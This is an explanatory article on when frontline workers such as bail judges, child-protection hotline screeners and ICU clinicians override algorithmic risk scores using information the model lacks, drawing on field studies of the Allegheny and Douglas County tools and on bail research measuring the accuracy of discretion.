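# When frontline workers override algorithmic recommendations using information the model lacks

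## What counts as an override, and what can a worker know that a model cannot?

Algorithmic decision aids give the person deciding a case an estimate of how likely some outcome is. Child protection agencies use them to sort reports of neglect, courts to help decide who waits for trial in jail, and hospitals to judge which patients are likely to recover. The person usually makes the final decision, and quite often goes against the algorithm. Defenders of this arrangement argue that a judge or hotline worker may have information about the case that the algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) raise the opposite concern in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city: discretion can also bring back the biases and mistakes that led agencies to adopt algorithms.

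A feature is a piece of recorded information that a model takes as input, such as a defendant's number of prior arrests. The model uses these features to compute a risk score, which ranks cases by the predicted chance of a stated outcome. A recommendation is the action the tool suggests, usually by applying a cutoff to the score, such as release below it and detention above it. An override is a worker's decision that departs from the recommendation, or from what the score implies under the agency's rule. The number of overrides therefore depends on the cutoff, which is a policy choice. If two courts used the same model and their judges made identical decisions, the court with the stricter cutoff would record more releases as overrides.

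Angelova and colleagues express this in notation. X stands for the features, which are available to both the model and the worker. V is outside information, meaning anything the worker knows about the case that is not among the features. Y is the outcome, which in bail equals 1 if the defendant would miss court or face a new arrest after release, and 0 otherwise. The model turns X into a score a(X) between 0 and 1. The designer picks a cutoff s, and the tool recommends release whenever a(X) ≤ s. The judge uses the score, the recommendation, X and V to form a separate estimate, h, and releases the defendant when h is at or below the judge's own cutoff, τ. An override is any case in which the judge's decision differs from the tool's recommendation.

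### Why a worker departs from a recommendation

The judge's rule can differ from the model's because the judge wants a more lenient or more severe cutoff, even while ranking defendants by risk in the same order. The judge may also weigh the shared facts X differently, for instance by treating parole status as a stronger warning than the formula does. This is not necessarily a mistake, because many bail tools, including the one in this city, are deliberately simple and only roughly approximate the best prediction their inputs allow. A judge could in principle beat them with the same facts. Finally, the judge may have information outside X. Only this outside information gives the judge an advantage that a better formula using the same features could not match, and most of the case for frontline discretion depends on that advantage.

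Suppose a hotline supervisor closes a report on a family that the model ranks near the top. The supervisor may think the county investigates too many families, or may regard a long history of mental health services as weaker evidence of danger than the model's weights imply. Or the caller may have mentioned that the children moved in with their grandmother last week. All three cases look the same in the data, which show a high score and a closed report. Administrative records usually contain the score and the decision, but they contain the later outcome for only some cases. For example, a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss court, so there is no outcome to record. Researchers call this gap the selective labels problem. The records rarely contain the motive, and even a written reason may give little detail. Pretrial officers in the bail study noted aggravating factors in about 10 percent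 of cases, most often a perceived threat to the community, a conclusion that leaves open what the officer had seen or heard.

A further complication is that a worker may care about some outcome other than Y. The law largely removes this difficulty in the bail study, because it allows judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct. Child protection has no such single aim. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that is supposed both to keep children safe and to connect families with services. A screener who closes a high-scoring report may accept the prediction entirely and still think an investigation is the wrong response.

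V also need not be useful. One example from Angelova and colleagues is the result of the local football team's last game, which can affect a judge's decision but has no bearing on whether the defendant will come to court. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower term, "unobservables", for features that influence the outcome and that the model lacks. The wider definition suits the study of overrides better, because the dispute is usually about whether the worker's extra knowledge bears on the outcome. V can improve a prediction only if the chance of Y given X and V differs from the chance given X alone. Even then, the worker must move the estimate in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.

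### The broken-leg case

The standard example of outside information that passes this test comes from *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957) by Paul Meehl, a psychologist who spent much of his career comparing expert judgment with statistical formulas. A sociologist has an equation that uses age, academic specialty and an introversion score to predict whether a certain Professor X will go to the movies on a given night. It gives a probability of 0.90. Then the family doctor reports that Professor X has just broken a leg. Meehl wrote that no sensible sociologist would stick with the equation.

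Meehl also explained why the formula lacked the fact. Broken legs are rare, and the sociologist's sample of several hundred cases did not contain one, so no statistical procedure could have given the item a weight. The sociologist can still use it with confidence, relying on general knowledge that a broken leg belongs to a larger class of immobilizing injuries and that going to the movies belongs to a larger class of activities that require moving about.

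The example is persuasive because nobody doubts the fact or its effect, which is to lower the probability from 0.90 to almost nothing. Very little of what a hotline worker hears over the telephone is that certain, and Meehl did not mean the example as a general license to override. He returned to it with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), which reviewed studies of diagnosis and prognosis. Clinicians who were free to depart from a statistical conclusion found too many exceptions, and more of their departures were wrong than right. The three thought that clinicians might outperform the formula if they overrode it more sparingly, but added that nobody had yet studied this adequately. Their evidence concerned mainly psychologists and physicians. It is a reason to be suspicious of overrides by judges and hotline workers, but these need to be tested on their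 own cases.

### Kinds of outside information

The formula left out the broken leg because broken legs are rare. Much of what frontline workers know is missing from models for other reasons, and the reason affects how far one should trust that knowledge.

Workers may know facts that are too recent for the model to include. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) covers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a risk score from 1 to 20 that this Pennsylvania county uses for reports of child maltreatment. Hotline staff who distrusted the score pointed to families whose situation was improving because they were receiving services, an improvement the tool could not take into account. The software caused part of the delay because developers had at first linked some variables to database tables that are filled only later in the process, so the model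 could miss data already in a temporary table.

Workers can also learn from direct observation. Holstein and colleagues describe field studies in which teachers compared an AI system's reports about students with the students' body language and what the students said they found hard. Sometimes the teachers then interpreted the recommendation differently or decided that it did not fit the situation.

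A third kind is speech or free text that the model does not read. A hotline model may take in a code for the type of allegation, while the screener hears the caller's whole account and can ask questions. This is nearly the reverse of a broken leg, since every case has a call and the model lacks the information only because nobody has turned it into a feature. The information is also second-hand. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) point out that agencies often decide whether to investigate without visiting or speaking with the family, so the screener's knowledge beyond the file is largely limited to what the caller chose to tell.

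Workers may also know how a record came about. One early component of the AFST predicted whether someone would report the same child again. Its developers later conceded in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) that a high score could reflect a custody dispute, in which calls about the same issue keep coming. The model counts those calls, but a screener who recognizes the dispute has a reason to discount them, even though it does not prove that the complaints are false.

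Finally, designers or lawmakers leave some facts out on purpose, such as race. The county said it excluded race from the AFST because including it did not improve accuracy, but admitted that other features, such as criminal justice history, correlate with it. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city see the defendant's race and gender on the same report as the score, which uses neither. In the notation, race is therefore part of V, like a broken leg, and a judge who acts on it is technically using outside information. Legal limits on old records also keep facts out of a model. Pennsylvania expunges an unfounded maltreatment report after one year and 120 days. After that, a screener who remembers the family can still draw on the report, but the AFST cannot.

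Most of this information could in principle be recorded. Holstein and colleagues mention a model that predicts recovery after cardiac arrest from brain-wave signals alone. The physician also has a series of recorded test results, which the model could use but does not.

### How the Allegheny tool enters a decision

Much of the field evidence on overrides comes from the AFST. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the tool in August 2016. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped to develop it, describe how a report is handled in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. A teacher, relative or neighbor raises a concern, and state staff classify it. The county must investigate every allegation of abuse as state law defines it, and the score plays no part in those cases. The county can choose whether to investigate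 the other reports, which are mostly allegations of neglect and made up 11,751 of the 15,768 it received in 2017.

A call screener records the allegation, identifies the children and adults involved, and looks up their history in a data warehouse that links child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and other county records. Then the screener runs the tool. In its later versions, the model estimates each child's chance of being removed from home by court order within two years. It converts that chance to a score from 1 to 20, which ranks the child against past cases the developers used for comparison. A score of 20 means the top 5 percent, 19 means the next 5 percent, and so on. In April 2017, about one in ten reports got no score because the county held too little data on the people involved.

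The tool shows the screener only the highest score among a family's children, or a label that depends partly on that score. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of an imaginary family whose children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18. The alleged victim is the youngest, but the county's rule classifies the whole family as high risk because of the oldest child's score. The audit also warns against reading a score of 20 as near-certainty of removal, since courts remove fewer than half of the children who receive it.

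The screener reviews the score, the allegation and the family's history, then recommends either screening the report in, which sends it for investigation, or screening it out, which closes it. A supervisor makes the final decision. According to Kawakami and colleagues, who watched the work at the hotline office, the supervisor may disagree with the screener, the score or both, and may send the report back for more information. To screen out a report with a score of 18 or higher, the supervisor must go through a separate override process. If the report is screened in, the investigator never sees the score.

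The county used to call these top scores "mandatory" screen-ins, with quotation marks because supervisors could override the score. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff screened in 61 percent of reports with these scores, compared with 31 percent of reports with low scores. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said staff screened out the rest partly because many of the children were older and the allegations did not strike staff as abuse or neglect. It added that hospital data confirmed an elevated risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury, among these children. Staff did have information the model lacked, because its first version did not use the content of the allegation. But their objection seems to have been at least partly about what child protection is for, and no additional fact about the family would settle that.

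Version 2 replaced the first model at the end of 2018. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the prediction of repeat reports and kept only that of removal. They also set explicit defaults for extreme scores. A score above 17 with a child under 16 on the report produced a "high-risk protocol" label, and a supervisor who wanted to close the case had to justify this in writing. A "low-risk protocol" recommended closing reports that had low scores and involved only older children. The developers put 24 percent of reports in the high-risk group and 4 percent in the low-risk group. For the other 72 percent, the screen showed a score but the county made no recommendation, so a supervisor could disagree with the score but had no recommendation to override.

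The county has since adjusted these rules. By April 2024, according to a research summary from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the low-risk label covered scores from 1 to 12 when every child was at least 7 years old, and supervisors regularly overrode both defaults. In protocol cases the label replaces the number, so a screener cannot tell an 18 from a 20. A third version of the model was in use by 2023, and the county still uses the tool. The department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page now describes the score as the likelihood of "harm" within two years. "Harm" is looser than the outcome the developers trained the model to predict, a court-ordered removal, so a worker who takes the description literally may misjudge what the score leaves out.

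Version 2 also moved the boundary between X and V. The county had at first kept the current allegation out of the model so that the algorithm would assess long-term risk and the screener would judge the allegation alongside it. Screeners asked for the allegation to be included, and the county agreed because this raised their confidence in the score. A screener who discounted a high score because the allegation sounded minor was using outside information in 2017, but in 2019 was adjusting for something the model had already counted. The developers also removed most of the behavioral health fields from the model because the definitions of diagnoses had changed and no longer matched the older data.

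## What do frontline workers say the tool leaves out?

Workers at the Allegheny hotline had used the AFST for about five years when Kawakami and colleagues studied them. The researchers spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They followed 32 calls, and for seven of them the screener used the score in making a recommendation. They also watched two supervisors decide on 14 reports, and asked all thirteen workers when they did and did not trust the score.

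People may describe their reasoning differently to a visitor than to a colleague. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead uses verbatim transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county videotaped 52 meetings shortly after it introduced a risk score, the Douglas County Decision Aide. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports. Like the AFST, the Decision Aide ranks children from 1 to 20 by the predicted chance of removal from home within two years. The county gave the score to randomly chosen teams and told them to look at it only after discussing the case and forming a view.

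### Who is in the child's life

Many of the facts workers mentioned are about which adults have contact with the child. One Allegheny screener recalled a high score that seemed to come mainly from the father's records. The screener knew the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. Nothing else suggested immediate danger, so the office overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no record of the visit, and the workers sent the report for investigation.

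The AFST uses the records of the people the screener lists on the report, but it does not account for how each of them is related to the child. One screener described a mother with no child welfare history whose report became an automatic screen-in once it included the father, because he had children with other people who had long histories. Another gave the example of a father whose history still counts toward the score even though he last saw his son, now 15, when the boy was 3. This screener admitted that staff often do not know about such an absence either, since they learn of it only if someone mentions it on the phone.

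Caseworkers in Douglas County raised the same objection. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight. The child was spending part of the time with a new step-parent, and the score contained no information about that person.

Of everything workers described, these facts are the most like Meehl's broken leg. Someone can check whether a man is in jail, and it is easy to see why his absence would lower the risk he poses. But the AFST predicts removal over two years, and a father in jail today may be home in six months. The step-parent case is harder still, because the team had good reason to discount one adult's history but also had reason to worry about another adult, whose history it may not have known.

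### Old records and recent changes

As researchers watched, an Allegheny screener found that a parent had a criminal history but a clean record for the past decade. Other details suggested that the parent had "started a new life", and the screener decided that the old offenses had no bearing on the report. This inference is reasonable, but much less certain than the one about the father in jail. A model estimates the average risk among families with a given record, and that average already includes some parents who turned their lives around. The screener improves on the estimate only by recognizing which parents have done so. It is also unclear how much the old record raised the score, because the criminal justice features that Kawakami and colleagues name concern whether the child was on juvenile probation at the time or within the past year.

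Caseworkers in Douglas County correctly thought the score would miss recent events, because the model used nothing from the current report. They mentioned parents who had stopped taking medication or going to counseling, and a divorce that seemed to have set off a parent's drinking and drug use.

The same teams also cited timing as a reason to close cases. They screened out a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about substance use were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. The model already used past involvement with the agency, so in this case the caseworkers were looking at the same history and thought it mattered less.

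A tool can also miss things because it covers too short a period. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes eight months of fieldwork at a private agency that provides foster care services to about 900 families under a state contract. The researchers attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on a longer study in the same child welfare system, which it identifies as Wisconsin's. The state requires the agency to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) tool. A caseworker rates a foster child on 104 items. Software uses the ratings to recommend mental health services and a level of foster home, and to set the foster parents' payment.

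The CANS ratings cover the child's behavior over the previous 30 days. A staff member told Saxena and Guha about a child who has a severe mental health crisis every year around the holidays, when one of the foster parents has to quit work to provide full-time care. Everyone involved knows the crisis is coming, but the form has no place to record it. A clinical therapist at the agency said that children often behave worse when they start therapy, because they are beginning to face what happened to them. Anyone who only compares two sets of ratings will mistake this for a failure of treatment.

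The caseworkers did not know about the therapist's concern. When the researchers described it to a supervisor, the supervisor agreed and added that trauma does not always show in behavior. Workers therefore differ in the outside information they bring to the tool. A caseworker with no training in therapy could have no reason to question the same rising scores.

### The caller and the allegation

Allegheny screeners thought a lot about why people call. One described "retaliation reports", in which parents in a custody battle repeatedly report each other until the score alone is high enough to prompt an investigation. During the visits, a few screeners handled cases whose high scores they attributed to repeated reports. After speaking with people connected to the families, they concluded that the callers were feuding or had misunderstood another culture's way of raising children.

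In Douglas County, caseworkers generally believed health workers and police officers but repeatedly doubted statements from young children and from adults going through a divorce.

Judgments about credibility seem easier to get wrong than the other kinds of outside information in these studies. A parent in a custody battle has a motive to exaggerate, but is also one of the few people who regularly see the child. A young child may be the only witness. Screeners hear the caller's story and tone of voice, which may be hostile, and have to infer the rest. When they discount repeated calls as a feud, they also set aside a feature that the model includes because past families with many reports were more likely to have a child removed later.

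Workers had a stronger case when they said the tool leaves out the content of the allegation. The later AFST uses only a broad category, such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse" or "Parent/Child Conflict". Screeners said they learn little from "Parent/Child Conflict" until they know what the conflict was about. Caseworkers in Douglas County did not consider a parent's regular drinking enough for an investigation, but they took a different view if the parent was driving the child while drunk. They also paid attention to combinations, such as a physical fight while a restraining order was in force. A statistical model could in principle learn that some factors are more dangerous in combination, but only if someone records each factor.

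Details can support a decision without settling it. One Douglas County team closed a neglect case with a score of 19. A caseworker pointed out that the child showed no sign of malnutrition, that he got soap to wash with, if only in small pieces, and that he had eventually got home from school. Another team could have used the same details to argue for an investigation. The details gave a fuller picture of the home than the score did, but the caseworkers still had to decide how bad conditions must be before the county steps in.

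In a similar disagreement over truancy in Allegheny, a supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that high scores are easy to recognize as wrong when the only complaint is that a 15- or 16-year-old is skipping school. The supervisor thought the family's contact with various public programs was raising the score and had nothing to do with truancy. Truancy is a minor allegation, but a teenager reported for it can be in danger for other reasons. The county's hospital data had shown that older children with high scores, whom staff often screened out, did face a higher risk of serious injury.

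### What a worker can see or find out

Hotline screeners rarely meet the family, but hospital clinicians are in the same building as the patient and can often get the missing information within minutes. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues gave 24 intensive care clinicians the records of four past patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to think aloud while choosing treatments. For three of the patients, an AI system recommended amounts of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

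Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before deciding. They mentioned ultrasound and the straight leg raise, a bedside test of whether a patient will respond to more fluid. One physician said that if the AI recommended a different amount of fluid, they would go into the room, do both tests and decide from the results. Another argued that one or two bedside measurements would be more reliable than any information the algorithm had. Three clinicians wanted to see how ill the patient looked. Teachers in the field studies that Holstein and colleagues describe similarly compared an AI system's reports with their students' body language.

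The physician who would run the tests was responding to a disagreement by looking for new information. Other clinicians wanted to wait. One did not strongly object to a recommended vasopressor but preferred to start with fluids and add the drug if the patient had not improved within a couple of hours. Waiting would show how the patient responded to fluids, information that neither the clinician nor the model had yet. The tool gave advice in four-hour steps, and several clinicians were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for that long.

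Sivaraman and colleagues found that 12 of the 24 clinicians accepted some parts of the AI's advice and changed others, which they call negotiation. Together these clinicians made 36 decisions with the AI, and in 14 of them they agreed with the advice on fluids or vasopressors but not both. Such decisions are hard to classify, and a study that records only "followed" or "overrode" has to put each of them in one group or the other.

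Wisconsin caseworkers got their information from relationships that last for months. A supervisor told Saxena and colleagues that some foster parents stand by a child no matter what, that this is sometimes all the child needs, and that CANS has no way to record that commitment. Other staff objected to a checklist for detecting sex trafficking, which the state requires for foster children over 10. If a child shows three "at-risk" signs or one "high-risk" sign, the caseworker must refer the case to a special team.

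One case manager had a teenager with a long-term boyfriend. Colleagues who looked at the checklist asked whether he was a boyfriend or a pimp. The manager knew the girl, had spent a long time earning her trust, and was sure she did not need a referral. The manager may well have been right, since knowing that a girl has a boyfriend is not enough to distinguish a relationship from exploitation, and the checklist cannot go further than that. But a referral would also have moved the girl to a new case manager, which the manager had both professional and personal reasons to want to avoid, and nobody outside the manager's relationship with the girl could easily check the manager's judgment.

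### Facts about the response rather than the risk

Some of the information workers said the tool lacked would not improve its predictions. Douglas County teams said they screened out four reports because the family was already in contact with social workers or the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counselor. State rules allowed staff to deal with new concerns within an open case. The children may have been at just as much risk as their scores implied, but a second investigation would have added little.

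In Wisconsin, CANS may recommend a residential care center for a child with severe needs when no center has a place. Staff then put the child in a group home or foster home that is poorly equipped to help. An Allegheny supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 to avoid overloading the office's investigators. All of these workers knew something relevant to the decision that the model lacked, but only the knowledge about existing services concerned the particular family. A test that compares their decisions with later harm would count decisions made because of a shortage of places or the investigators' workload as prediction errors.

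The largest disagreement of this kind in Allegheny was about what the screener is supposed to decide. Screeners said they look for immediate danger, while the AFST predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. Some were willing to consider the longer term but did not know how to combine it with what they had heard on the call. Others thought a two-year prediction was the wrong basis for the decision. One screener added that the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, because only the agency can remove a child.

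The same conflict arose in a public job placement service. Holten Møller and colleagues, whose study Kawakami and colleagues summarize, held design workshops with caseworkers, data scientists and software developers. The data scientists focused on predicting who would be unemployed for a long time, but the caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of help, so adding features to the prediction would not have resolved the conflict.

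### What happened when the score disagreed

In the Douglas County transcripts, when a very high or very low score matched the caseworkers' decision, they noted the agreement and moved on. One caseworker said that a low score "sounds about right". The teams paid little attention to scores in the middle. One team that could not decide whether a case justified an investigation looked up the score, an 8, and remained just as uncertain. A caseworker on another case called 12 "a very neutral number", and another described middling scores as useless.

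Eiermann and colleagues explain this mainly by the fact that teams had to screen each report in or out and could not postpone the choice. A score of 8 or 12 did not clearly favor either option. The tool also showed the percentage of children at each score who later left home, but caseworkers did not discuss those percentages. The percentages might not have helped much, because predicted risk changed only moderately across the middle of the scale.

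The caseworkers were partly right to ignore these scores, though calling a 12 neutral suggests that they mistook a ranking for a probability. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and even a score of 20 meant only a 35 percent chance. A child with a 12 was therefore more likely than not to stay at home. Whether such a risk justifies an investigation is a policy question, and Douglas County had set no cutoff. Allegheny screeners had the same difficulty with scores between about 10 and 14, which they generally disregarded. Supervisors there complained about these "yellow" reports.

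Caseworkers discussed the score at length only when it surprised them. They made a game of guessing it, and in one exchange a caseworker stuck with a guess of 8 after hearing that the family did not have much history. They rarely reopened the case after a surprise. Instead, they looked for a reason why the score was off. Eiermann and colleagues sort these explanations into three groups:

- The model gave too much weight to a family's history, so that scores were too high for families with long records and too low for families with none.
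- The model overreacted to particular risk factors, especially alcohol.
- The model lacked context, such as custody arrangements or help the family was already receiving.

Only the last of these is directly about information the model lacked. The other two are mostly claims that the model had the right facts but weighed them badly. Caseworkers had little basis for judging that, since nobody had taught them how the model weighs its 460 inputs.

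In all the transcripts, the researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times by leading the team to reconsider facts it already had. One was a report of physical abuse that the team had planned to close for lack of information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to some cuts on the child that nobody could fully explain. The other was a report of sexual abuse that the team had planned to close because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said somebody needed to talk to the family, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case.

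Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether reports with higher scores were more likely to lead to an investigation, and found no significant association. The estimated change in the log-odds of an investigation was −0.02 for each point on the scale, with a standard error of 0.04. They take this as further evidence that the score did not change decisions. It also suggests that caseworkers' decisions and the model's scores reflected different dangers, because otherwise higher scores would have gone with more investigations even if nobody had seen the scores. But the sample is too small to establish this. With that standard error, the odds of an investigation could still have been about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1.

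Although caseworkers often disregarded the score, Eiermann and colleagues found no open resistance to the tool and no sign that staff saw the score as a threat to their authority. Other research has found such resistance in criminal justice. Teams looked up the score as instructed and treated it as something to discuss. The researchers suggest that the tool may have been too new to provoke opposition, or that caseworkers, who tend not to stay long in the job, are in a weaker position to resist than parole board judges. A simpler explanation is that caseworkers had little to resist, because the score arrived after the discussion and did not require the team to do anything.

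Feelings were stronger in Allegheny, where supervisors had to justify an override in writing. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues "I hate it" and thought the score should have no role. The interview method may explain part of the contrast, because asking workers about a tool invites complaints that they wouldn't raise in a busy meeting.

The Wisconsin staff did not object to scoring itself. Their agency had developed its own tool, 7ei, which a team uses to discuss and score seven areas of a child's life, such as relationships and the caregiver's capacity to cope. The tool makes no prediction, and the team uses the scores to follow a case over time and plan help. Of the 20 people Saxena and colleagues interviewed, 17 valued 7ei because it left room for open discussion, and 18 were frustrated by how little room CANS left them.

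### What workers thought the model already contained

To correct a score for a missing fact, a worker has to know that the fact is missing. Workers in all of these settings guessed what the model used, and many of their guesses were good. Allegheny screeners correctly believed that repeated reports and younger victims raise the score. But they and others were wrong about some important inputs.

| Tool | What some workers assumed | What the model did |
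|---|---|---|
| AFST | The type of allegation has little or no effect on the score | Included broad allegation types from 2018 |
| AFST | Receiving public assistance raises the score | Stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| AFST | The more people on a report, the higher the score | Gave higher scores for more parents, victims or alleged perpetrators, but lower scores for more children |
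| Douglas County Decision Aide | A parent's criminal record raises the score | Used no criminal records of parents |
| Sepsis treatment system | The advice rests on central venous pressure, a measure of blood pressure near the heart | Relied more on other measurements, including blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function |

One Allegheny screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, although the model had included them for years. When the screener added allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse to a truancy case and reran the tool, the score went up.

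This mistake leads to double counting. A screener who mentally lowers the score because the allegation is minor repeats an adjustment the model has already made, and ends up with an estimate that is too low. Workers can also make the opposite mistake, leaving out information they have because they assume the model already counts it. A Douglas County caseworker guessed that one score was low because the family's only history was a single charge of drunk driving. Another guessed that a score would have been 1 without the family's several criminal cases. The model used child welfare and public benefits records, so neither the charge nor the cases could have affected the score through a parent's criminal record.

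Allegheny had told its staff little about the model for fear that they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Screeners tried to work out how it scored families. They bet on scores before running the tool, and sometimes ran it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. One asked the interviewer which features the tool used, and another wondered whether dead relatives counted. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 when nothing in the report appeared to have changed. Several workers came to regard the tool as unreliable, which gave them another reason to discount it even when they had no additional information about the family.

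Secrecy explains only part of the confusion. Douglas County gave every caseworker three hours of training, which covered the data sources and explained that the score did not reflect the current report. Yet one team blamed a high score on alcohol after reading about a parent's drinking in the current report. The drinking could have raised the score only if earlier records also mentioned it. Some caseworkers admitted that they had not read the training materials.

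Clinicians can have the same problem. In the sepsis study, the physician who expected central venous pressure to matter learned otherwise from a chart of the five most influential measurements, and said that guessing where the advice came from took extra mental effort. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) covers radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital and how they deal with AI tools whose reasoning they cannot see. The departments used the tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age.

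### Stated reasons and actual decisions

Interviews and transcripts are the best source on what kinds of outside information exist. No database would have shown that a father was in jail or that a child had a crisis every winter, and a researcher can check whether such a fact was among the model's features. These accounts are much weaker evidence of why a worker made a particular decision. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed a recommendation of theirs. The researchers later saw the same screener change a decision from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was below the threshold for a mandatory screen-in.

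In Douglas County, teams usually explained what the model must have missed after they had reached a decision and seen a score that conflicted with it. The missing information was real, but they brought it up only when they needed to defend a decision. The researchers never heard anyone criticize a score that agreed with the team, although a model that lacks information about custody arrangements lacks it in those cases too.

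The sepsis study shows that experts can disagree with a model even when they have no outside information about the patient. The participants saw the patient's data on a screen and a short description that didn't help them choose a treatment. They asked for bedside tests such as a leg raise or an ultrasound but could not do them, so test results cannot explain the disagreement. After seeing the AI's advice, they chose the same combination of treatments as the AI in only about 42 percent of decisions, compared with 33 percent when they had not seen it. Sivaraman and colleagues had deliberately chosen cases in which the AI departed from common practice, so the low agreement is weak evidence of how often clinicians would disagree with it on a ward. Eight clinicians said they expected the AI to follow treatment guidelines, and several thought its fluid doses were absurdly small. The model also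 sorted all patients into 750 groups, so a clinician could have noticed a detail in the data that the grouping had obscured.

Workers may also have useful information but not act on it. Allegheny staff believed an analytics team was monitoring how often they overrode high scores. Some said they sometimes sent a report for investigation against their own judgment so that nobody could accuse them of not using the tool. Supervisors found the written justifications tedious, and several workers had given up commenting on scores because the replies only explained why the score was right. They thought they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to. A fall in overrides at such an office could mean that the model had improved or that staff had stopped challenging its scores.

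None of these studies followed the families or patients to find out whether the worker's information led to the right decision. The Allegheny screeners who investigated because of a visiting relative may have protected a child or put a family through a needless investigation. Workers are also more likely to remember and retell cases where they believe they caught a mistake.

In Wisconsin, some disagreements do not appear in the records as overrides. Caseworkers could not reject what CANS produced, but they entered the ratings themselves, so they changed those instead. According to Saxena and Guha, staff raised the scores of the child with the yearly crisis before the holidays. They also raised scores because foster parents threatened to leave over money, or because a parent who had received $1,500 for one child expected the same for the next. Experienced caseworkers taught new ones how to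 do this without attracting attention. In the agency's data, the child about to have a crisis and the child whose foster parents want more money both appear to have greater needs, and in both cases the caseworker seems to have followed the tool.

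## How can one tell whether an override rests on real information?

A screener can check that a father is in jail. To find out whether using such facts improves decisions, a researcher needs to know what happened to the people concerned, and often what would have happened if the worker had decided otherwise. Researchers have made the most progress on this question in bail decisions, where the law defines the outcome, courts record it, and thousands of defendants come before dozens of judges.

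In bail decisions, the selective labels problem hides crucial evidence about overrides. If a judge detains a defendant with a low risk score because something in the file looks alarming, nobody will find out whether the judge was right. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, pointed out that the decisions under study determine which outcomes are observed, so the released defendants are not a random sample of everyone arrested. Cash bail adds a further complication. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the judge sets an amount and the defendant then pays it or does not, so a defendant's money also helps determine whether the outcome is observed.

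If judges used only the features X, a researcher could match each detained defendant with a released one who had the same record, and assume that the two would have behaved alike. But when a judge jails one of two defendants with identical records because of something else in the file, the two may not have behaved alike. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations which ignore such private information can mislead. Researchers can learn less about detained defendants from released ones when the judge's outside information is better.

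One way around the problem is to study a court where the researcher can see everything the judge sees. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a randomized trial in Utah of the PSA, a risk score that many courts use. Judges there made the first release decision from paper files, without a hearing. The researchers had the same charges, police affidavit, criminal history search and score, so they could plausibly assume that defendants with similar files posed similar risks. The judges still had information that the score lacked, because the score did not use the affidavit. In most frontline jobs, the worker also has information that the researcher does not. For example, a hotline screener hears the caller's voice, and a physician examines the patient.

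### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

Besides missing outcomes, differences in release rates make decisions hard to compare. Suppose one judge releases 70 percent of defendants and another releases 95 percent, and both rank defendants by risk equally well. The lenient judge will have a higher rate of misconduct among the people released, because the additional releases are riskier. A tool set to release only the safest half of defendants would have a lower rate than almost any judge, but following it would also mean jailing many people who would have come to court.

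Angelova and colleagues, whose study the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025, therefore hold the release rate fixed. Let M be the share of a judge's released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest. The researchers find the score cutoff at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as the judge, and estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have had there, Mₛ. Their measure of the judge's discretion is the difference:

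ΔM = M − Mₛ

A positive ΔM means the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate, while a negative ΔM means the judge chose whom to release better than the algorithm would have. ΔM is exactly zero for a judge who overrides only out of leniency and otherwise ranks defendants as the algorithm does, because both would release the same people.

A hypothetical judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 144 (18 percent) offend or miss court. If the court had instead released the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores, 125 of them (15.6 percent) would have done so. The judge's discretion raised that rate by 2.4 percentage points.

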